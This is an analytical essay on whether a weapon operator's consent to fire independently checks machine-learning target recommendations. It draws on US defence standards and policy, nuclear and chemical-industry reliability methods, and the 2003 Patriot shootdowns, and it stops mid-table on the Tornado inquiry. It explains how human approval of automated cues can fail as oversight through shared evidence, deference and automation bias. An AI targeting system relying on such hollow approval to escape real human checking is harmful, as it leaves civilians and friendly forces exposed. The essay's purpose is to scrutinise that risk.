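# Is an operator's consent to fire an independent check on a machine-learning recommendation?

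## What a consent-to-fire rule does and what it guards against

Consent to fire is a deliberate human action, such as pressing a button, turning a key or clicking on a screen, without which a weapon will not release at a given target. Armed forces have built versions of it into their weapons for decades, but the work that comes before it has changed. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes decision-support systems that fuse intelligence, nominate targets and prioritize them. The operator then accepts or rejects the machine's suggestion, or cue, which may be a target label, a ranking or a recommendation to engage. A wrong cue labels an invalid object, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian vehicle, as a valid target.

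Safety arguments for these weapons often count the person's approval as a barrier separate from the software. Two barriers that fail independently are much safer together than either one alone, but the second adds little if the person tends to go wrong in exactly the cases where the software does. This worry is an old one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft even though trained crews were at the consoles.

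### One engagement, from sensor to weapon

In an invented case, simpler than a real engagement, an armed drone flies above a road. Its thermal camera sends images to a classifier, a program that engineers have trained on labelled pictures to sort objects into types. The classifier labels one object on the road "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. The score is above a threshold someone chose beforehand, so the display draws a red box around the object and puts it at the top of a list. The operator looks at the box, the label and the picture underneath, then presses the consent switch, which closes a gap in the firing circuit. If the circuit's other conditions also hold (for example, someone has armed the weapon and the object is in range), a launch pulse reaches the missile, which flies to the spot inside the box.

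The consent switch in this chain is an interlock, a device or rule that blocks a dangerous action until a stated condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, has an interlock that prevents it from running until the door is closed.

Interlocks are very good at preventing unintended and unauthorised launches. Static, a short circuit or a software bug may put a launch command on the line, but the command cannot get through while the switch is open. The open switch also stops a launch that nobody with authority has ordered, so long as only authorised people can reach it. (Planners can guard against one rogue person at the switch by requiring two authorised people to act.) Engineers can test this protection directly by applying stray voltages, working the switch thousands of times and counting the failures. The protection is weaker where the "switch" is a click that travels through the same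 computer as the cue, because a bug in that computer could fake the click.

Suppose the object on the road is a crane truck, the classifier misidentifies it, and the operator presses the switch anyway. The circuit works as designed. It registers only whether the switch was pressed, so a closed switch is good evidence that somebody pressed it but not that the target is valid. Any protection against the classifier's mistake has to come from what the operator knew beforehand and how she used it.

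Some interlocks depend on facts about the target. They can hold the firing circuit open if the target is on a map of protected sites, or if an aircraft answers a radio query with a friendly code. These interlocks may stop some wrong cues, but they would do so with or without the operator, so anyone making a safety argument should not credit her with those stops.

### Authority, accountability and catching mistakes

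People ask for consent for at least three different reasons, and arguments about "human control" tend to run them together.

One purpose of a consent-to-fire rule is to keep the decision to use force with a person who has the right to make it. That decision covers more than identifying the target. Summers notes that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser advises on whether it should, given the effect on allies, local people and an eventual settlement. A commander can decide these questions while relying completely on others for the facts, as commanders have always done.

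Another is accountability. A consent rule produces a name and a time, so that investigators know later whose decision it was. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable at every level of command. A log of consents serves that aim even if every consent in it was a mistake. (Whether it is fair to blame an operator who had no means of spotting the error is another matter, and the log won't settle it.)

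The rule is also meant to catch mistakes, by having the operator refuse when the cue is wrong. Only this one of these purposes needs an independent check, meaning one that is no more likely to fail when the thing it checks has already failed. Suppose an operator overlooks one invalid target in fifty when she works alone. For her consent to be independent of the classifier, she must do no worse on the objects that the classifier has mislabelled. Those may well be the hard ones, such as a truck under a tarpaulin or an aircraft with a broken transponder.

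An operator who approved every wrong cue would catch no errors, but she could still exercise formal authority and leave a perfect record of who decided. Authority exercised on false premises is arguably hollow, since a judgement about whether to strike a launcher is worth little if the object is a crane truck. Authority is therefore worth more when somebody also catches the mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a consent switch catches them.

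### How the operator's error comes to follow the machine's

Shared evidence means the operator and the algorithm rely on the same sensor data or records, so one fault misleads both. For example, glare in a drone's only camera washes out the red cross on a lorry's roof, and both the classifier and the operator identify the lorry as military.

Deference means that the operator follows the cue even though the available evidence alone would have led her to a different answer. For example, she accepts the on-screen label "missile launcher" although the crane's hook is clearly visible in the picture and she would have called the object a crane truck without the label.

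Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to overlook what it omits, instead of searching and judging for oneself. For example, an operator stops enlarging the picture before she consents to fire because the red boxes have been correct for a long time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the automation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. A consent rule applies mostly to errors of commission, since the operator isn't asked to consent to firing on an object that the classifier never flags. But she can still make an error of omission when she approves a target, such as missing a family standing next to a launcher because the classifier marked only the launcher.

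These causes differ in ways that matter for a safety argument. An operator who is alert, sceptical and unbiased can still approve a wrong recommendation when she and the system share the same evidence, because nothing on her screen contradicts it. More training will not help her see a red cross that the screen doesn't show. With deference, the operator has contrary evidence but accepts the system's label anyway. Automation bias is a standing tendency that leads to deference on particular occasions, but an order to trust the system or a shortage of time can also cause it.

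Deferring to the classifier can also be reasonable. If the classifier is right more often than the operator, she will make fewer errors overall by following it. But her approval then adds no information about whether the recommendation is correct, so people making a safety argument can't count her as a further safeguard unless she judges for herself.

Kahn and colleagues give an example from outside the military of how far the tendency can go. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong, people preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. They had plenty of time to think, more than an operator has with a target on the screen.

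### What the US safety standard grants for an operator

The operator is credited as a check in engineering documents as well as in speeches. *MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the discipline of finding hazards in a design and reducing them. It is unconfirmed whether the department revised the standard in 2025 or 2026, so what follows describes edition E.

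The standard treats software differently from hardware because engineers cannot estimate its reliability in the same way, according to reasoning quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools. Instead of using a failure rate, they judge how severe the possible harm is and how much control the software has over the hazard. The degree of control is called the "software control category". Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call the use of these categories a unique feature of the standard. Category and severity together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum work that a programme must do on the software. A wrong shot that kills someone is a catastrophic hazard, the highest severity, for which the scheme is as follows.

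| Control category | Role of the software | Index | Minimum work on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As for category 1 |
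| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or other control entity must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each hazard | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
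| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | No safety-specific work |

If the drone's classifier is wired straight to the launcher, it falls in category 1, and the programme must do the full set of analyses, including analysis of the code. If an operator must consent before the launcher fires, the programme can argue for category 3, which doesn't require analysis of the code. It might even argue for category 4, which doesn't require analysis of the design either. A wrong shot needs the operator's press, so she can avoid the mishap by doing nothing, and on a literal reading that fits "need not act". (Moving only from category 1 to category 2 gains nothing at this severity, because both give index 1.) The classifier is the same program with the same wrong cues, whichever category it is given.

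Reducing scrutiny of the software perhaps loses less for machine learning than the table suggests. A classifier's mistakes come mostly from its training data and learned numerical weights, so a line-by-line reading of the code would not find many of them. In-depth safety testing also stays in place down to category 4. But the operator's presence justifies less scrutiny only if she can catch the software's errors, so somebody ought to establish that she can before the scrutiny is reduced.

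Read carefully, the standard is stricter than this use of it. Besides a person who completes the command, the definition of category 3 includes redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and for software that issues commands it assumes redundant sources of safety-significant information. An operator whose only screen is fed by the same camera as the classifier is hard to describe as a redundant source. A programme that claimed category 3 based on her consent alone would be claiming independence it had not shown. But the category definitions include no test for whether a person counts as independent, so whether the stricter reading is applied depends on how hard the safety engineers and their reviewers push for it.

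A related convention makes the safety estimate depend even more on the operator. Analysts use a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures, to work out how likely an accident is. Under the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, which engineers use alongside the standard, an analyst with no supporting analysis or assurance rationale must give a software error a probability of one, which means assuming that it happens. This is a sensible precaution, but in the drone's fault tree it leaves the operator's figure as the only one that lowers the estimated probability of a wrong shot. That figure should be her wrong-approval rate, the share of wrong cues that she approves, rather than her error rate when she works without a cue, which may be much lower.

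### Who selects the target under Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomy in weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. One of the directive's stated purposes is to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

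Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. A ship's defence against incoming missiles leaves seconds, while a planned strike on a building may leave days. The standard does not require anyone to keep constant control of a weapon or approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 edition, corrected the common misreading that the directive banned autonomous weapons or required a "human in the loop", a phrase absent from the department's policy. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new edition grew from 15 pages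 to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits.

Operator consent matters under the directive chiefly because it helps determine a weapon's class. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator supervises it and can halt it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It remains semi-autonomous even if software finds candidate targets, cues them to the operator and ranks them, as long as the operator still selects which to engage.

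A weapon's class affects whether it needs senior review. A proposal for an autonomous weapon has to pass this review, which CSIS called "incredibly rigorous", unless the weapon fits an exemption. A weapon that has no mode in which it selects targets itself, and so depends on an operator to select them, does not need senior review, but it still goes through testing and legal review like other weapons.

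Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the US firm Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be autonomous but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous weapon, by design and by operating procedure.

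The definition therefore requires only that the operator select the target, whether or not she has any grounds for doing so besides the machine's recommendation. A person who studies a second sensor for ten minutes and a person who clicks on the top line of a list have both "selected" a target. This is a reasonable standard for authority and accountability, but it does almost nothing to guard against a wrong cue. That protection depends on the undefined phrase about appropriate judgement.

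The text may change soon, or may already have changed. NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. No update had appeared in public by early October, and press reports in September still cited the January 2023 edition, but an unpublished update could exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The revised doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

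### The approval button in Congress

That assurance was challenged on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the growing concerns, and listed five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university.

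Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported for Military Times that witnesses at the session told members that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions shaped by AI. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder and director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, disputed that an approval button demonstrates human control. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston made related but different points.

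Mysyshyn's claim follows from the wiring and doesn't depend on statistics, since the button transmits a press regardless of how much thought, if any, the operator gave it. Some operators with approval buttons surely still catch errors, but finding out how often requires measurement, because testimony can't establish it.

Diplomats in Geneva argued over a similar provision earlier that month. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian negotiators deleted from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Checking a target requires more of a person than approving one. The text is still a draft, and the delegations are due to meet again in November.

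## How much safety a human check adds when its errors are linked to the machine's

Suppose a weapon system shows its operator 10,000 cues over a campaign, and 1% of them are wrong. If the weapon fired on every cue, it would make 100 wrong engagements (leaving aside misses and duds). A consent rule lowers that number only by as many of the 100 as the operator refuses. For any one cue,

chance of a wrong engagement = chance of a wrong cue × chance of approval given that the cue is wrong.

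This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every weapon and every operator. The operator's wrong-approval rate is the chance that she approves a cue given that it is wrong, and it fully measures her contribution to catching mistakes.

### Why the operator's ordinary error rate is the wrong number

Measuring an operator's wrong-approval rate takes some trouble, because somebody has to plant wrong cues and count how many she approves. Her unaided error rate is easier to measure. An examiner shows her unlabeled pictures of invalid objects and counts how many she calls targets. Suppose the rate is 5%. Using that figure in the identity assumes that she errs as often when the machine has wrongly cued an object as she does unaided. On that assumption, her check reduces 100 wrong engagements to 5, a twentyfold improvement.

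That step assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's. Deference and automation bias can break this assumption by changing her answer once she sees the classifier's label, but it can fail even if she never sees the label.

Suppose there are 1,000 invalid objects, 900 in plain view and 100 half hidden under tarpaulins. The classifier never mislabels an object in plain view, but it calls half of the hidden ones targets, which makes 50 mistakes, or 5%. The operator works in another room with her own camera and also gets none of the plain objects and half of the hidden ones wrong. Suppose too that, among the hidden objects, her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. She will still approve half of the classifier's 50 mistakes, because all 50 are hidden objects and she gets half of those wrong. Her wrong-approval rate is therefore 50%, even though she deferred to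 nobody and shared no equipment. That is ten times the 5% the examiner correctly measured as her error rate across all invalid objects.

A link between the two sets of errors can also make the human check more effective. A classifier may make some mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as taking an oddly shaped shadow for a vehicle, and the operator's wrong-approval rate on those could be well below 5%. An analyst can't tell from the two error rates alone whether the link strengthens or weakens the check.

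### The nuclear industry's dependence formulas

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations met this problem decades ago, with workers who open valves and check each other's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the manual finalised in 1983, warned that analysts who "naively" assume independence can badly underestimate how much people contribute to failures. In their example, a worker must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the chance of forgetting one is 1 in 100. The chance that both stay shut is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if a worker who forgets one valve is certain to forget the other.

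Swain and Guttmann's preferred remedy is to measure: have people do both tasks many times and count how often they fail at the later task after failing at the earlier one. Where nobody has such data, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, and each level has a formula that turns the basic error rate, n, into an error rate given an earlier failure. Applied to the 100 wrong cues and an operator with n = 5%, the formulas give these results (the counts are long-run averages, hence the fractions):

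| Level of dependence | Error rate given an earlier failure | Value at n = 5% | Wrong engagements per 10,000 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | n | 5% | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19n)/20 | 9.75% | 9.75 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6n)/7 | 18.6% | 18.6 |
| High | (1 + n)/2 | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five formulas as a weighted average of 1 and n, a + (1 − a)n, where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. A natural reading is that in a share a of cases the earlier failure makes the later one certain, and in the rest the person errs at her usual rate, n. For the operator, a would be the share of wrong cues that she cannot or does not question.

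It follows that her wrong-approval rate can never fall below a, however skilled she is. At high dependence, training that cuts her unaided error rate from 5% to 0.1% only brings the wrong engagements down from 52.5 to about 50. Moving from high to low dependence with no training at all brings them down to 9.75. (A shortcut in the method hides some of this. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, allow analysts to use round values of 5%, 15% and 50% for the three middle levels, but only when n is 1% or less. At n = 5% they need the full formulas.)

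The unaided error rate also rises under stress. Bell and Swain tell analysts to double the error rates of experienced staff under moderately high stress if the task is step-by-step, and to multiply them by five if it involves making decisions or keeping track of several things at once. By that rule, an operator who errs on 5% of pictures in a quiet classroom might err on 25% in combat. She would then approve 25 of the 100 wrong cues even at zero dependence.

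### Choosing a level of dependence

The choice of row changes the answer by a factor of twenty, but Swain and Guttmann admit that they have only guidelines for making it, not set rules. Dependence grows as two actions become closer in time, space and function, and as the people involved become more alike in training, status and responsibility. An analyst in doubt between two levels should take the higher.

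Their best illustration is a customer who gives his records to a firm that prepares tax returns. If he has recorded a false but believable expense, the firm can't detect it, so dependence is complete for errors of that kind. If he also works out his own return separately, his arithmetic errors are unrelated to the firm's, so dependence is zero. If he only checks his own sums by adding the same column again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding the column in the opposite direction lowers it, but not to zero, because he will probably misread a 3 that he wrote to look like an 8 both times.

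An operator can therefore be independent of the classifier for one kind of error and completely dependent on it for another. A single figure for the operator's dependence on the classifier averages over very different kinds of error.

Bell and Swain work through a case closer to the consent switch. During a coolant leak at a reactor, one control-room operator works the safety panels while a second is on the telephone, directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. They judge that the second operator will mostly rely on the panel operator to get the panels right but will still catch about half of his errors, and they class this as high dependence. A weapon operator who presses a switch seconds after a cue appears, on the same screen, with other duties to attend to, is arguably in a similar position. That would mean 52.5 wrong engagements rather than 5.

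But applying the formulas to a machine and its operator goes beyond their main use. Swain and Guttmann built the model mainly for one human task followed by another, though they do mention dependence between events in a system and the human reaction to them. The model also leaves out the favourable case in which an earlier failure makes a later one less likely. Swain and Guttmann thought such cases were rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate, but they may be more common between a person and a classifier that fails in odd ways.

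The weights rest on judgement. Swain and Guttmann rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint failures look implausibly rare. A scale with steps at roughly a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from independence to certainty raised the estimated risk far too much, even for "low" dependence. They settled on about 5%, 15% and 50% as interim values that gave "believable answers", and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than forty years, although Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them in their handbook.

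Yang and Park have begun to do so. Students started up a simulated reactor, and the researchers counted how often a student who failed at one action also failed at a later one. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated weight ranged from 20% to 100%, above the handbook's "moderate" level in every case. The evidence is thin because each estimate rests on 12 to 16 runs, with both actions failing in only one or two of them. Every listed pair had at least one such double failure, so pairs with weaker links may be missing. A preliminary result relevant to consent is that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display.

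Newer methods require more than choosing one of five levels. In a model published in 2021 by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the analyst works out how the failure of one human action changes the situation in which people take the next. For a consent switch, that would mean working out how a wrong cue affects the operator's expectations, her attention and the time she has left. This is a better approach, but it still requires evidence. Without a trial on the actual system, an analyst can say only that the consent rule leaves between 5 and 100 wrong engagements, and probably more than 5.

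### Faults that defeat both safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes two or more safeguards fail. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who uses one set of test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If miscalibrating all three required three independent errors, each with a chance of 1 in 100, it would happen one time in a million. But if he sets up the test equipment wrongly, which they also put at 1 in 100, every instrument will seem to need adjusting, and he may adjust all three to the wrong value. They estimate that in nine cases out of ten he will become suspicious when the second instrument also seems to be off. That leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that he miscalibrates all three, a thousand times the estimate for independent errors.

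A suspicious pattern sometimes alerts the technician to an error. An operator could notice a fault in the same way if it made the classifier find twenty missile launchers on one stretch of farm road. She is less likely to notice wrong cues that come one at a time, because if 99 cues in 100 are correct, she mostly sees the classifier getting it right.

Shared evidence also limits how much a human check can add, however suspicious the operator is. Suppose a missile launcher and a crane truck, each under a tarpaulin, show up on a thermal camera as the same warm rectangle. The picture is equally likely whether the object is a launcher or a truck, so by Bayes' rule a person who sees it should keep the same odds she had before she looked. Any way of deciding from the picture alone, by eye or by software, must approve trucks at the same rate as launchers.

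Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cues are warm rectangles of this kind, 970 of them launchers and 30 of them trucks. If the operator approves them all, she approves 30 wrong engagements. If she refuses them all, she loses 970 valid ones. If she refuses one in ten, she stops 3 engagements of trucks but also rejects 97 launchers. Studying the picture for longer won't change that ratio. To do better, she needs to know something that isn't in the picture, for example that there is a building site at the end of the road.

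If she approves the rectangles, those 30 trucks go through even if she makes no mistakes on the other 70 wrong cues. If she wrongly approves 5% of the other 70, the total is 33.5, which is what the weighted average gives with a = 0.3. So unless she is willing to refuse valid targets that look the same, a is at least the share of wrong cues that look just like correct ones in the shared data, and deference can only increase a.

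An operator who uses the same camera as the classifier can still catch some of its mistakes, because a classifier can misread good data. If the crane's hook is plain to see and the software ignores it, a careful person looking at the same image can notice the error. The limit applies only where the data can't separate the two kinds of object. How often that happens depends on the sensor and the targets, so nobody can work it out from the operator's skill or training record.

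### The gain from two judges with correlated errors

Two judges' evidence can be identical, fully separate, or partly overlapping. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out signals from noise, provides a way to measure how much a second judge adds at each degree of overlap. Suppose each judge scores every object on how much it looks like a target. Valid targets score higher on average, but the scores are noisy, so some invalid objects also score high. A judge's sensitivity is the difference between the average scores of valid and invalid objects, divided by the typical size (the standard deviation) of the noise.

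Now take two judges with the same sensitivity and average their scores. The gap between valid and invalid objects stays the same, but the noise shrinks, because one judge's high error sometimes cancels the other's low one. How much it shrinks depends on the correlation, r, between their errors. The variance of the averaged noise is (1 + r)/2 times that of one judge, so

sensitivity of the pair = sensitivity of one judge × √(2/(1 + r)).

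With unrelated errors (r = 0), the pair is 1.41 times as sensitive as either judge alone. With r = 0.8 it is only 1.05 times as sensitive, and with r = 1 there is no gain. If each judge alone wrongly accepts 5% of invalid objects and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones, and the noise follows a bell curve, the pair reduces both error rates to about 1% at r = 0 but only to about 4.1% at r = 0.8. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since at r = 0.8 even an unlimited number would be only 12% more sensitive than one.

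Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, treat the general case, in which an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, the correlation between their observations and how good each detector is. The formula above also assumes an ideal pair, one that combines both members' full scores and weights them correctly. But a consent switch transmits only yes or no, and the operator may never see how close the classifier's score was to the threshold.

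People do not always give correlated sources the right weight. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, reports that the correlation between information sources affected how heavily team members relied on each, sometimes in a way that wasn't optimal. An operator could easily make a similar mistake. She might think a picture probably shows a launcher, then become nearly certain when the classifier agrees. If the classifier's label came from the same features of the same picture, she has counted one piece of evidence twice.

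### What chemical plants allow for an operator

Companies in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, face a more practical version of the question because they have to decide how much equipment to buy. Many use layer of protection analysis, which *Understanding IPL Boundaries (2018)* dates to the early 1990s. The analyst takes one cause that leads to one bad outcome and lists the layers that could prevent that outcome. Each layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layers so that the analyst can multiply the frequency of the cause by each layer's chance of failing.

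An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a protection layer. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, calls this practice fairly common and questions whether companies do enough to ensure that the operator has the 90% chance of success it implies. At 90%, an overflow that would otherwise happen once in ten years happens once in a hundred.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards (2013)* found that some companies credit alarms with no reduction in risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction. One reason for giving no credit, according to *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs (2011)*, is that human error rates at a site are hard to estimate and measure.

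Teaching material from Purdue University sets out the conditions for the credit. An alarm must alert the operator, so a reading on a dial isn't enough. Someone with a procedure and training for responding to the alarm must always be where it sounds. The operator needs about 20 minutes before the hazard develops. The analyst may credit the operator only once. If the accident began with the failure of a control loop (a sensor, a controller and the valve or pump it drives), the analyst may not credit a layer that uses equipment from that loop.

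The ban on shared equipment is needed because one fault can both cause an accident and disable the alarm for it. If a tank's level sensor sticks at "half full", the controller keeps the inlet valve open and the tank overflows. A high-level alarm that uses the same sensor stays silent, so even the best operator has nothing to respond to. Her 90% success rate applies only to alarms that sound. With a separate level sensor, the alarm would sound and the 90% could apply.

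A weapon operator with one screen would do badly under these rules. A wrong cue begins the accident. If the error arose from the camera and the operator's only picture comes from that camera, an analyst following the rule would give her no credit for catching it, and the estimate would stay at 100 wrong engagements instead of dropping to 10. She would fail the other conditions too. Engagements often leave much less than 20 minutes and, most importantly, she gets no alarm. The plant operator hears a signal when something is wrong, but the weapon operator sees the same red box whether the cue is right or wrong, so she must first discover that there is a problem.

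To keep estimates safe, the chemical engineers' rule gives the operator no credit, even though she might catch some errors. The nuclear formulas would give her partial credit, which is closer to the truth if the analyst knows how closely her errors are linked to the machine's. If the analyst doesn't know, the chemical engineers' rule seems the better default. A programme given unproven partial credit may do less work on the software, while one refused credit has a reason to fit a second sensor or measure what the operator catches.

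### The valid engagements that a veto loses

An operator who judges for herself will also sometimes refuse a correct cue, a loss not counted so far. If she errs on 5% of valid targets as well as 5% of invalid ones, a fully independent veto stops 95 of the 100 wrong engagements and loses 495 of the 9,900 valid ones. That is about 5.2 valid engagements lost for each wrong one stopped.

*Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports a related drawback of strict voting rules in a laboratory experiment. Groups of five or seven people looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. They did best under a simple majority and worse as the rule required more of them to agree. A consent rule is strict in this sense, since firing requires both the classifier's recommendation and the operator's consent. A strict rule can still be right, but only if a wrong engagement is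 worse than a missed one.

How much worse it has to be depends on the quality of the classifier. With the same operator and 10,000 cues:

| Share of cues that are wrong | Wrong engagements stopped | Valid engagements lost | Valid lost per wrong stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 53 |

As the classifier improves, an operator who vetoes with the same accuracy blocks more correct recommendations for each mistake she prevents. An operator who was clearly worth having alongside a poor classifier may be hard to justify alongside a very good one, unless her judgement improves too.

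Linked errors change this trade-off in different ways depending on their cause. If the operator follows the cue half the time and judges for herself the other half, she stops 47.5 wrong engagements and loses 247.5 valid ones. Both numbers halve, so she still loses 5.2 valid engagements for each wrong one she stops. If she always judges for herself, but half of the wrong cues look exactly like valid targets that she always approves, she again stops 47.5 wrong engagements. However, she still refuses about 5% of the valid targets overall, so she loses about 10.4 valid engagements for each wrong one she stops. Shared evidence is the worse case, because the commander loses about as many valid engagements as with a fully independent operator but avoids only half as many wrong ones.

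For a planned strike, the case for accepting the 495 refusals is strong. A wrong engagement may kill a family or a friendly patrol, and nobody can undo it. A refused target is usually still there an hour later, so the operator can ask for another picture and approve the strike then. Many of the 495 refusals are therefore only delays, and the veto loses well under 5.2 valid strikes for each wrong one it prevents. Even if all 495 strikes were lost for good, a commander who would give up six valid strikes to avoid killing one lorry-load of civilians should want the veto.

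Self-defence is a harder case. Suppose twenty real missiles are heading for a ship and the operator must approve each shot. If she has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, there is a 64% chance that she refuses at least one. There may be no time for another look, and the missile she doesn't fire on may kill everyone aboard. Other defences might still stop it, but a refusal here can lead to as many deaths as a wrong shot, or more. Checking separate evidence also takes seconds that the crew may not have, even when she approves the shot.

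But this argument covers only objects that really are missiles, and the operator doesn't know which those are. If the radar contact is an airliner with 200 people aboard, shooting it down may kill as many people as a hit on the ship would. The table also applies here, and when one cue in ten is wrong, the veto stops about two wrong shots for every valid shot it loses. So the case against a veto in self-defence depends on the classifier being very accurate in the conditions of that particular attack. A low error rate on a test range doesn't establish that it will be that accurate with crowded airspace, damaged equipment and friendly aircraft returning to base.

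## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and later air-defence errors

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews routinely worked in crowded airspace, with missing equipment and with friendly aircraft returning from missions. Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows each object as a track, a running record of position, speed, course and assigned identity. Its computer labels each track as an aircraft or some type of missile. Soldiers watch the tracks from a van at each battery, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

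*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot follows a consent rule and fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the war.

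US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. That means 18% of the engagements were wrong, but the rate at which crews approved wrong cues depends on how many aircraft Patriot's computers mislabelled in total. If the computers mislabelled only those two, the crews stopped none of the errors, but if they mislabelled 20 and the crews held fire on 18, the crews stopped 90%. The public summaries of the investigations don't give the total, so the shootdowns are evidence of how the human check failed but not of how often it failed.

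### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that as the pilot began his descent, a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The battery queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. It received no answer, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

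The crew had followed their rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. The board did not ask whether a more alert crew with the same screen could have corrected each one, so the answers in the last column are inferences from its findings.

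| Factor | What the RAF board found | Could a more alert crew have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them | Not by alertness alone. A crew that knew how broad the criteria were might have doubted the label |
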